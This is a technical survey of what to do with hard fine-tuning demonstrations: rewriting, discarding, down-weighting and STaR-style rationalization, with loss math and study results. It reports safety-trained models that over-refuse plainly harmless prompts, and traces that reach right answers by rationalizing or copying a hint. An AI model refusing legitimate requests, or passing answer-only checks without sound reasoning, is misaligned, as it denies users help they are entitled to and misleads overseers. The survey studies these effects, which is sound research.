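# Rewriting hard training demonstrations instead of discarding them: methods and evidence

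## What makes a demonstration hard, and what can be done with it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Pretraining on large amounts of text sets these probabilities, and developers then adjust them in post-training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into three methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

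SFT trains a model, the student, to imitate demonstrations. A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response, such as a competition problem with an expert's solution. The target is the response used in training, which may be the original or a replacement. A rewrite is a replacement written by a model (the rewriter) that has seen the original response or at least its final answer. A teacher is a model that supplies or guides the student's targets, and it may be a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. For problems that need reasoning, the response usually includes a trace, which is the written reasoning before the final answer.

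Developers disagree about what to do with demonstrations that are hard for the student. The right choice depends on why a demonstration is hard and on how SFT treats text to which the student assigns low probability.

### How SFT treats an improbable token

For a prompt x and a target made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the SFT loss is a sum over positions:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a target token at p = 0.6 adds 0.51 to the loss and one at p = 0.01 adds 4.61. Training changes the model's weights to bring the sum down. The change starts at the logits, the raw scores (one per vocabulary item) that the model converts into probabilities. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, give the gradient of one token's loss with respect to the logit of vocabulary item v as

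pᵥ − 1[v is the target token]

This gradient is the model's probabilities minus a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. A target at p = 0.01 therefore has a gradient of −0.99 on its own logit, and a target at p = 0.6 has −0.40, so the improbable token's gradient is about two and a half times as large. Its size never exceeds 1, however improbable the token. Some derivations of SFT reweight samples from the student and contain a factor of 1/p, which is unbounded. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, warn that this factor does not appear in the ordinary SFT gradient.

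The formula also shows which tokens lose probability. The entries of the gradient sum to zero, so an upward push of 0.99 on the target comes with downward pushes totaling 0.99 on the other tokens. If the student had put 0.95 on one rival token, that rival takes nearly all of the downward push. If it had put 0.01 on each of 99 alternatives, each is pushed down by only 0.01. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the case with one strong rival a "confident conflict". Their example is a model that would label an object a "ball" but must learn to write "truncated icosahedron". The gradient at the logits is only modestly larger with the single rival, with length 1.37 compared with 0.99 for the spread-out alternatives. Diao and colleagues argue that fitting such tokens does its real harm by overwriting representations the model uses elsewhere. In their pilot experiment,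 leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated the harm.

The harm is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities during training on a new task. A model that learns to call software tools, for example, may get worse at arithmetic. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, attribute forgetting to the gap between the text in the new dataset and the text the model would write itself. *MixSD* (2026) applies the same hypothesis to single tokens, proposing that unlikely tokens force larger changes to the weights than likely ones, and that these changes disrupt earlier behaviour. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, focus on the trained model instead of the data. They found that forgetting correlates with how far the model's output distribution on the new task has moved from the original model's.

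Researchers describe the gap with two terms from reinforcement learning. On-policy data are sampled from the current student, while off-policy data come from another source, such as a human expert or another model. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches. It compares on-policy reinforcement learning to playing one's own games without a coach and being told only who won.

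*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) stresses that ordinary SFT is off-policy. Rewriting aims to make the SFT targets more in-distribution, meaning more likely to be what the student would write when it sees only the prompt. It cannot make the data fully on-policy, because the student keeps changing after the rewriting is finished. That may matter in practice, since *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that correct answers sampled once from the initial model were not enough to prevent forgetting, whereas fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

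### Improbable, unsolved, or wrong

The word "hard" covers three conditions in this literature, and they call for different treatment.

A response may be hard because the student gives it low probability, as is often the case with human-written solutions in mathematics. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, call these solutions didactic because they leave out steps that a human reader fills in ("solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain...") and lack the backtracking and self-correction found in the traces of some reasoning models. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) adds that people tend to write up a solution after they have found it, so conclusions come before the steps that support them. The paper also reports that training on human solutions revised by hand into the order of discovery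 still gave much lower accuracy than training on model-written traces, so missing steps and ordering are evidently only part of the difference between the two kinds of text.

A problem may instead be hard because the student never solves it. Researchers establish this by sampling. The usual statistic is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With n samples of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

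pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One correct answer in ten samples gives an estimated pass@5 of 0.5. "Never solved" always means "not solved in this many attempts", and the number matters. Zhao and colleagues sampled ten answers per problem, while Mendes and colleagues kept only problems that their student failed 32 times. A student with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and 32 times in a row about 3% of the time, so a set selected by ten failures will contain many more problems within the student's reach.

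Low probability and repeated failure tend to occur together. Zhao and colleagues found that the log-probability of the original solutions was highest for problems a student solved alone, lower for those it solved only with the solution in view, and lowest for those it failed even then. Their averages run to minus several hundred, which suggests that they summed log-probabilities over whole responses, so some of the trend may be due to harder problems having longer solutions. Low probability can also occur without failure, since a student may solve a problem easily by its own route and still give an expert's terse proof a very low probability.

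An example can look hard simply because it contains an error. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, observed that the examples with the highest loss are often noisy and impossible to learn from. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined programming tasks for reinforcement learning and found that 74% of the tasks a model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, against 20% of those it sometimes solved. Those tasks have tests but no responses to imitate, so the percentages do not carry over directly to demonstrations. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports a case closer to SFT, in which a manual inspection of a mathematics dataset found that almost all of the trivial-looking questions labelled "Hard" and lacking a worked solution had wrong reference answers.

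Rewriting works well for improbable responses and unsolved problems, but it makes a wrong label more harmful. The rewriter is given the wrong answer, and an automatic check then compares the rewrite with that same answer. The check therefore rejects a rewrite that solves the problem correctly and accepts one that reaches the wrong answer through plausible reasoning. The student then trains on the error in fluent, probable text, without the high loss that might have revealed it. Wrong labels need to be corrected or removed, ideally before rewriting starts.

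### One skipped step, written three ways

Suppose an expert's solution jumps straight to a result, and the student assigns a probability of 0.01 to the single token that makes the jump. A rewriter could spell out the missing step in more tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. The table compares the jump with short and long versions of the spelled-out step.

| Version | Tokens | Probability of each | Summed loss | Loss per token | Probability of the whole step |
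|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's jump | 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 1.0% |
| Short expansion | 4 | 0.6 | 2.04 | 0.51 | 13.0% |
| Long expansion | 10 | 0.6 | 5.11 | 0.51 | 0.6% |

The four-token version is easier than the expert's jump by both measures. The ten-token version is nine times easier per token but less probable as a whole, because at a loss of 0.6 per token, its total loss exceeds the expert's at the tenth token.

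The sum reflects how likely the student is to write exactly this text, and it penalizes any rewrite that adds words, even though adding words is often the purpose of rewriting. The average reflects how surprising a typical token is, and Wang and colleagues use it to score rewrites. However, it can hide a single token to which the student assigns a very low probability. In a 100-token response where the other 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.6, the expert's jump raises the average loss only from 0.51 to 0.55.

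Spelling the step out increases the total push on the target logits, from 0.99 for the jump to 1.6 for the short expansion and 4.0 for the long one. The rewrite replaces one nearly maximal push with several moderate ones at different positions. Whether this harms the model's other abilities less depends on how those pushes combine in the weights, which can't be determined from the logits alone and has to be tested by experiment.

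### Drop, keep, down-weight or rewrite

Dropping hard demonstrations takes little effort and removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the material the student most lacks. When experts wrote the solutions, it wastes money too. Mendes and colleagues cite a cost that can exceed $1,000 per example.

Keeping the demonstrations unchanged preserves everything the expert wrote, but it also applies their full gradient to the student. Mendes and colleagues describe a severe loss of reasoning performance when models that have already learned their own way of reasoning in post-training imitate expert solutions directly.

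Down-weighting keeps the text and multiplies each token's loss by a factor, usually between 0 and 1. Methods differ in which improbable tokens they treat as worth learning. Dynamic fine-tuning uses the token's own probability as the factor, so the expert's jump contributes almost nothing to the loss. Diao and colleagues object that a low probability can mean either that the student is unsure or that it firmly expects something else. They weight each token by the entropy of the student's prediction, a measure of how widely the student spreads its probability, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A token that conflicts with a confident prediction then counts for little, while one the student is unsure about keeps most of its weight. *InfoSFT* (2026) favours tokens of middling probability, as a compromise between learning what is unfamiliar and preserving what the model can already do. All of these rules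 change only how strongly the student moves towards the expert's text, so they cannot supply a step the expert left out.

The student can rewrite hard demonstrations itself. Yang and colleagues show the student the instruction and the original response, labeled a "reference answer", and ask it to write its own response using the reference as a guide. A verifier then checks that the rewrite is still correct. For mathematics, the verifier can be a simple rule that extracts the final answer and compares it with the original's. Wang and colleagues add a second model that judges the reasoning, though they acknowledge that nobody has audited its judgments against human ones. When no rewrite passes, the pipeline uses the original demonstration as the target, a step known as fallback. Fallback avoids losing examples, but rewriting is most likely to fail on the hardest demonstrations, so the originals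 that stay in the training set are disproportionately the ones the student is least able to imitate.

A stronger model can do the rewriting instead, and it may succeed even when the student cannot follow the expert's solution at all. However, its text is in-distribution for itself and not necessarily for the student. Thinking Machines notes that a student imitating a teacher in this way can also pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. For the hardest problems, a suitable teacher may not exist.

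### Two gaps

A rewrite has to resemble what the student would write while preserving the content of the original, and improving one often worsens the other. The expert's unedited solution has all of the content but may be far from anything the student would write. Using the student's unaided answer removes that mismatch, but the answer is wrong on problems the student never solves.

A rewrite's distance from the student's habits is easy to misjudge, because the rewriter has the solution in its prompt and the student will not. Wang and colleagues note that, in prompt-based rewriting generally, text that is likely given the question, the reference solution and a request to rewrite may not be likely given the question alone. In the example of the skipped step, a rewriter with the result in its prompt might give the expert's jump a probability of 0.9 and copy it unchanged, while the student,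 given only the question, still gives that token 0.01. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the likelihood of each rewrite with the reference solution removed from the prompt.

A rewrite's distance from the original's content is harder to measure, because a matching final answer is little evidence of how the argument reached it. Mendes and colleagues found that a model that can see the expert solution often forces its derivation to reach the result given there, which they call a rationalization shortcut. Such a trace can pass a check on the final answer and be easy for the student to imitate, yet omit the argument that made the expert's solution worth collecting.

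## Discarding hard examples: evidence for and against

Discarding hard examples takes almost no computation, so rewriting them has to work clearly better to justify the extra computation. When a prompt has several candidate responses, the developer can discard those that suit the student badly and still train on the prompt. But if it has only one, discarding that response also removes the prompt and whatever skill it would have taught.

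### Choosing responses that fit the student

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduced GRAPE, a method that collects responses to the same instruction from several models and keeps the one to which the student assigns the highest probability before fine-tuning. One test used 350,400 instructions from the post-training data of two open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, each with at least two different responses. The table gives each student's average over six scores covering chat, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

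| Responses kept for each instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| One at random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| All of them | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

The results labeled "Highest" in the paper appear to be for the least probable responses (those with the highest perplexity), because the text describes a lowest-probability baseline and no other row matches it. On that reading, with the same instructions and number of examples, choosing the most probable response scored 2.5 to 3.8 points higher than choosing at random, and choosing the least probable scored 2.0 to 3.5 points lower. GRAPE also beat training on all the responses, which is about three times as much data.

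This test did not check whether responses were correct, so probability may partly reflect quality. In a separate experiment on mathematics, logic and coding problems, Zhang, Dai and Peng filtered the new responses by their answers. GRAPE still beat training only on responses from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model in the pool, by 2.7 to 13.8 points.

Training data that fits the student model more closely does not always give better results. When Zhang, Dai and Peng trained students on solutions sampled from an already fine-tuned copy of the same base model, average scores were lower than with the original dataset, falling from 36.8 to 29.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.7 to 28.4 for Mistral-7B. They attribute the drop to less varied solutions, a risk that also applies to rewriting.

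Probability can also be a misleading measure of fit. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, studied perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. They found that redundant or step-by-step text often has low perplexity even when the student would rarely write that way unprompted. A response can also have high perplexity because its wording is improbable, even if its meaning matches the student's usual answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B reached 62.7% after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on answers that the model Claude gave directly. Yet Claude's direct answers had the lower perplexity, at 1.96 against 2.09.

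Ren and colleagues' alternative, self-aligned perplexity, measures the perplexity of a candidate response when the prompt includes the student's own answer to a different question as an example of style. This reversed the ranking in the GSM8K case, giving 2.26 for the step-by-step answers and 2.45 for Claude's. They use the measure to choose a way of generating data (a teacher and a prompt) from about 50 samples, then use it to generate the whole training set. This gave a modest gain, with an average accuracy of 64.19%, compared with 62.97% for the average strategy and about 63.5% for the best single strategy applied to every task.

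### Reachable teacher traces

Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, applied selection by fit to corrections of the student's mistakes. They call a trace reachable if it lies in a high-probability region of the student's distribution, so that each step is one the student could plausibly write next. Their procedure has four steps:

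1. The student attempts each problem five times. Problems it solves every time drop out.
2. The pattern of errors determines the teacher's instructions. If at least 60% of attempts fail and at least 80% of the wrong answers agree, the prompt asks the teacher to attack that misconception from several angles. If the wrong answers are more scattered, it asks for a complete, structured solution. If fewer than 60% of attempts fail, it asks for a minimal repair.
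3. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, sees one failed attempt and writes five corrections. Each keeps the attempt's correct opening, if it has one, and adds a new continuation.
4. Corrections with a wrong final answer drop out. The student scores the others, and the one with the highest score becomes the target.

For a problem q, a preserved opening a and a continuation with tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, the score is

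(1/n) Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | q, a, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

where n is the number of tokens in the first eight sentences of the continuation. Once the student is past its mistake, the later tokens are easy whichever correction it follows, so an average over the whole continuation would blur the differences between candidates.

Zhu and colleagues tested the selection step separately by training on a correction picked at random from the correct ones for each problem. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 76.6% with random selection, 77.3% with selection based on a score for the whole continuation, and 79.0% with selection based on a score for the first eight sentences. DeepSeek-Math-7B averaged 79.0% with random selection and 80.0% with the eight-sentence score. They chose eight sentences because that length gave the best average on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates the result slightly.

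The instructions to the teacher mattered more than the selection. With one generic prompt for every kind of error, Llama's average fell to 72.9%, and the eight-sentence score then beat scoring the whole continuation by only half a point. Selection can help only if the teacher produces a good candidate, which may be why the method did less well on harder material. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it trailed LEMMA, an earlier method that also trains on corrected mistakes, by 2.6 points with Llama and 1.8 with DeepSeek-Math. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the correctness filter may leave few candidates for difficult problems, and any problem on which the teacher fails is dropped from the training set.

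### Dropping difficult preference pairs

The strongest case for dropping whole examples comes from preference training, where each example is a prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference model. For each pair it computes a gap

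Δ = β [log p(preferred)/p_ref(preferred) − log p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected)]

where β is a constant, and the loss is −log σ(Δ), with σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of 0 gives 0.69, and a gap of −2, where the model favours the rejected response, gives 2.13.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty by this loss on pairs the scoring model had not trained on. For each of three random splits, they divided the dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and scored each half with the model trained on the other. They then averaged each pair's losses across the splits. The resulting ranking agreed closely with the order in which models learned to tell the two responses in each pair apart during training. That order was similar across runs with different data and random seeds.

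They then trained on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a model judges the answers, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.5% with the full dataset to 28.9% for Mistral-7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. The gains were smaller but still large after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers (15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama). Sorting the easy pairs by difficulty made little difference compared with shuffling them, so most of the benefit came from excluding the hard pairs.

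Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not simply mislabeled. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of a second dataset did not prevent the decline in performance. This test is crude, because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, swapping all of them would leave three quarters wrong. When a separate reward model (a model trained to score responses) chose which labels to swap, Mistral's win rate rose by only 0.6 points. Even so, Gao and colleagues consider two of the three hardest pairs that the paper prints in full to be mislabeled.

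Dropping the hard half also lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but 14.5% after training on the easy half, and the other three students lost between 0.8 and 6.1 points. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to the loss of much of the mathematics, which was in the hard pairs, and to the model often giving correct answers in a conversational style that the automatic grader did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral's accuracy back to 28.6%.

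A second study of preference data made the opposite recommendation. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap Δ. The loss rises as the gap shrinks, so these are the high-loss pairs that Gao and colleagues discard. On UltraFeedback, which both studies used, training on the hardest tenth gave a win rate of 19.5%, compared with 16.8% for the full set and 17.5% for a random tenth. The hardest tenth and the full set tied on the length-corrected win rate.

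The scoring models may account for some of the disagreement. Qi and colleagues computed the gap with a model that had already completed preference training, while Gao and colleagues used models trained on half of the dataset in question, from the same starting point as the student. A pair that is borderline for a well-trained model may be learnable for a student. The full dataset is also a weak baseline. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on a random tenth of the data gave a higher win rate than training on the full set for three of four datasets, so some of the benefit that each study attributes to its choice of pairs may come from training on fewer of them.

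### Evidence for keeping hard examples

Shang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the most direct argument for choosing hard examples for SFT in *The Harder The Better*. They started with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses, and used a reward model to remove the 80% with the lowest quality scores. They kept the harder half of the rest by one measure, then the harder half of those by another, leaving 5% of the original set. The first measure combines the level of thinking an instruction demands, according to Bloom's taxonomy (an educational scale from remembering to creating), with the number of disciplines it spans and how far apart they are. The second combines an example's length with how isolated it is from others in the dataset.

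On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 39.1% after training on this subset and 32.8% after training on all of Alpaca. However, it scored 37.0% after training on a random 5% of Alpaca, so about two thirds of the gain came from using less data. The quality filter may explain some of the remainder, but its effect can't be separated out without a random sample of the examples that passed it. The student's score before training is also missing, so it is unclear whether any of these datasets improved it.

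In a second experiment, Shang and colleagues had a larger model write 200 difficult questions on traditional Chinese medicine and 10,000 simpler ones. The model trained on the difficult set scored 61.8% on a 165-question medical entrance exam, and the model trained on the simpler set scored 58.8%, a difference of five answers.

In the ICML workshop paper *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured difficulty by how often the student failed. They took 5,000 prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, sampled 64 student responses to each, and had three judge models vote on whether each response was harmful. They discarded the prompts that never produced a harmful response and the few that always did. For each of the roughly 2,400 remaining prompts, the target was a randomly chosen safe response from the student. They trained on the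 half of these prompts with the highest rates of harmful responses.

The attack success rate fell from 11.5% to 2.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 20.1% to 1.1% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The models also became much too cautious. Across the versions trained only on adversarial prompts, the refusal rate rose from 14–22% to 74–94% for harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and from about 5% to 32–55% for plainly harmless prompts.

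Choosing the hardest prompts contributed little to these results, since a random half of the same prompts cut attack success to 3.1% and 0.9%. It mattered more when Gupta and colleagues mixed in an equal number of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, with helpful answers as targets. Attack success was then 5.1% with the hardest half and 7.9% with a random half for the larger model, and 3.4% and 6.8% for the smaller. But the hardest half also caused more needless refusals, for example 49% against 30% on one test of the larger model.

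Hard problems have a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) found that training on the 10% of problems a model failed most often brought gains of up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for easy problems. They used GRPO, in which a model learns by comparing its successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from problems it always solves. These results are weak evidence for keeping hard demonstrations in SFT, because under GRPO the model learns from its own attempts and never has to imitate an improbable response.

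### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study calls hard.

| Study | What counts as hard | Where the targets come from | What the study favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Dai and Peng | A response the student finds improbable | Other models | Dropping the response, keeping the prompt |
| Gao and colleagues | A pair with high loss for models like the student | The dataset | Dropping the hardest 40–50% |
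| Qi and colleagues | A pair with a small gap for a separate, already aligned model | The dataset | Keeping the hardest 10% |
| Shang and colleagues | A demanding, long or unusual example of good quality | The dataset | Keeping the hardest quarter of the filtered data |
| Gupta and colleagues | A prompt on which the student fails more often, but not always | The student | Keeping the hardest half, if safety matters most |

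The SFT results can be reconciled, since both fit the view that a hard prompt is worth keeping if its target is easy to learn. GRAPE removes improbable responses, while Gupta and colleagues keep difficult prompts and pair them with responses the student wrote. Rewriting also tries to pair hard prompts with easily learned targets. The prompts in the safety study were also only moderately hard. For the larger model, the hardest half of the pool included prompts with failure rates as low as about 9%, so the student already handled many of them safely in most attempts.

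Label quality also matters. Shang and colleagues removed four fifths of the data for low quality before looking for difficulty, so their hard examples probably contained fewer errors than hard examples in an unfiltered dataset.

Whether it helps to discard hard examples can depend on the amount of data, even when every label is correct. In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) analysed a linear classifier with N input dimensions and P training examples, where the hard examples lie close to the boundary between the classes. Dohmatob proves that when P is much larger than N and the classifier is trained on squared error, the best policy is to keep only the 2N hardest examples, or 80 out of 4,000 when there are 40 dimensions. The test error then shrinks in proportion to 1/P instead of 1/√P. When P is much smaller than N, it is better to keep an intermediate share of the examples, starting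 with the easiest, if the difficulty ranking is accurate, and to keep everything if the ranking is poor.

This theory covers only part of the problem, because its linear student can always represent the correct boundary, so it doesn't model solutions that are beyond the student. In Dohmatob's model, adding dimensions (and therefore parameters) while holding the data fixed moves the best policy towards keeping easy examples. But Gao and colleagues found that the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. A discard threshold tuned on one student may therefore remove examples that a larger student could use.

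The discarded examples may still teach something that the others do not. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) found that difficult examples, when placed in a model's prompt, tend to help less with related instructions. This suggests they are expendable, but an example that helps little with related instructions can still be the only one of its kind. Mistral's loss of accuracy on GSM8K shows how a chat benchmark can miss the gap left by removing such examples.

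The same problem affects any method that needs the student to succeed at least once. Gupta and colleagues had to drop the prompts on which all 64 attempts were harmful, because they had no safe response to use as a target. They dropped only 5 prompts for the larger model and 8 for the smaller, but these were the ones on which the models most needed training. As future work, they propose having a safer teacher respond to these prompts, the student rewrite each response in its own words, and the same judges check the result.

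## Reasoning backwards from the correct answer: STaR

A student that fails every attempt at a problem produces no correct response to train on. If the developer knows the answer, they can show it to the student, which writes reasoning that leads to the answer and then trains on that reasoning as if it had never seen the answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called this step rationalization and built it into a training loop, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The paper tested the loop on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by current standards.

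### The loop

STaR needs a dataset of questions and final answers. It needs no worked solutions beyond a few examples (ten for the commonsense questions), which go into the prompt to show the format. Each round has five steps:

1. The student attempts every question, writing a trace and then an answer.
2. Traces that end in the right answer go into the training set.
3. The student retries each question it got wrong, this time with the right answer in the prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the hint is the word "CORRECT" next to the right option.
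4. If the new trace ends in that answer, it joins the training set, and the hint disappears from the prompt.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on the whole set. The resulting model starts the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues restart from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, so one round improves the next only through the traces it produces. Without steps 3 and 4, the student trains only on problems it can already solve, and progress stops when a round solves no new ones.

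### What the hint changes

For a question x, the student normally samples a trace r from p(r | x). With the right answer y in view, it samples from p(r | x, y) instead. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

The hint therefore weights each trace by how reliably it leads to the right answer. Suppose a student writes a sound derivation 1% of the time and gets the right answer from it 90% of the time. In another 20% of its traces, it only rewords the question and then guesses. The remaining 79% always lead to a wrong answer. If the question is open-ended and a guess succeeds once in a thousand times, sound derivations make up 98% of p(r | x, y). If there are five options and a guess succeeds one time in five, they make up only 18%, and the rest are traces that reword the question before a lucky guess.

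Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *ExPO* that traces drawn from p(r | x, y) are on average at least as likely to lead to the right answer as traces drawn from p(r | x). In the five-option example, that likelihood rises from 4.9% to 33%, even though most of the traces still contain no reasoning. The result does not address whether a trace's argument is sound.

Sampling from a model with a hint in its prompt only approximates p(r | x, y), because the hint can also lead it to write traces that are improbable given the question alone. Zelikman and colleagues describe rationalization as an off-policy estimate of the loop's objective, the expected number of right answers. An exact estimate would weight each hinted trace by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. STaR weights all the traces it keeps equally, so a trace that depends heavily on the hint counts as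 much as one the student might have written without it.

### Results on three kinds of problem

Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and on GSM8K. "Data used" is the share of training questions that contributed to the final model.

| GPT-J training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Data used | GSM8K accuracy | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
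| None (worked examples in the prompt) | 36.6% | about 0% | 3.1% | about 0% |
| Fine-tuned on answers without traces | 60.0% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 69.7% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 86.7% | 10.7% | 28.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, rationalization brought GPT-J close to the 73.0% accuracy of a GPT-3 model that was about 30 times larger and fine-tuned on answers alone. Hinted traces made up half of the 17-point increase in usable data. The other half came from questions the student had learned to solve without a hint, which suggests that training on hinted traces also helped with other problems.

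Rationalization raised accuracy by 9.0 points (from 60.9% to 69.9%) when Zelikman and colleagues left the worked examples out of the fine-tuning prompts, compared with 3.7 points when they included them. They report the best development-set result from each run, which probably inflates all of the STaR scores slightly.

The GSM8K gain is too small to mean much. It amounts to about eight of the 1,319 test problems, and the run with rationalization had ten extra rounds. Hinted traces covered only 0.5% of the training problems, or about 37. For roughly 71% of the problems, the student did not reach the right answer even with the hint, so knowing the answer was little help to a model that could not work out the steps.

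The clearest effect of rationalization was that the student learned arithmetic faster. The task was to add two numbers of one to five digits, writing out each column and carry. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and reached 32% after one round with rationalization. Without rationalization, the student made little progress on sums of one length until it had mastered the length below, whereas with it the student improved on many lengths at once, though not equally. After 16 rounds with rationalization, its overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the written steps. The runs with rationalization also began with more training steps per round, because starting with that many steps without rationalization caused overfitting on one-digit sums.

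In mathematics, a more capable student can get more from a hint. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO and added a loss term that raises the probability of reasoning traces the student wrote after seeing the answer. On the hardest level of MATH, pass@4 was 23% with this term, 12% when the term used expert solutions instead, and 2% with GRPO alone. The untrained model solved only 9% of these problems with 128 attempts at each. However, the student was also learning from its own attempts, so these figures do not show what SFT on hinted traces would achieve alone. By contrast, Mendes and colleagues found that rationalization failed on competition problems that their student never solved.

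Zhou and colleagues attribute the hinted traces' advantage over expert solutions to their closer fit with the student model, which gave its own hinted traces a much higher probability. In separate DPO experiments, using hinted traces as the preferred responses worked better than using expert solutions in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on MATH with training data refreshed during the run, where expert solutions scored 53.6% and hinted traces 50.2%.

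### Right answers for the wrong reasons

STaR checks only the final answer. Zelikman and colleagues reproduce a trace for a CommonsenseQA question that asks where a person can gain knowledge other than from school or text. The student restates the question as a description of the answer, a place of learning that is neither school nor text, and then names "meeting". The answer is right, so the trace passes, although it gives no reason to choose a meeting over the other options.

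How much the final answer reveals about the reasoning depends on the task. When a model adds numbers, an error in the written columns almost always produces a wrong sum. On a five-option question, a guess is right about 20% of the time, and a simple rule such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question raises this to about 30%. Guesses succeed even more often on two-option questions, and Zelikman and colleagues leave open the problem of filtering out bad reasoning there.

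The hint weakens the check further, because the student can copy the answer. Another question asks where Billy might have been if he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The student wrote that people wait for flights at airports, but concluded that the answer was the train station, which was the hinted option. The label itself is doubtful, since "airport" was also an option. The example comes from experiments that left some hints in the training prompts to preserve the student's ability to rationalize, and the student had apparently learned that the hinted option was always right.

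Instead of using hints, one can sample more attempts at a higher temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained by the basic loop without rationalization. The higher temperatures produced more correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written steps degenerated into nonsense and the student stopped improving. Sampling ten attempts also takes about ten times as long as sampling one. These results come from a weak model and a filter that checks only the answer, so they don't show that high temperatures are harmful in general.

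Human raters preferred traces from a STaR model trained without rationalization to those GPT-J wrote before training. The comparison therefore doesn't show how raters would judge traces written with the correct answer as a hint.

### What students learn from hinted traces

Two later studies examined the effect of training a student on traces written with the answer provided. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write a trace and then judge which of two responses is better, so a random guess is right half the time.

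Mahan and colleagues found that training the student on its own traces that reached the right verdict left accuracy on UltraFeedback almost unchanged, at 67.4% compared with 67.8% for the untrained model. Training on traces written with the correct verdict given matched their best method, which reached 73.9%. But the model trained on these traces did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench, which contains different material. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the traces were too unlike the student's own reasoning.

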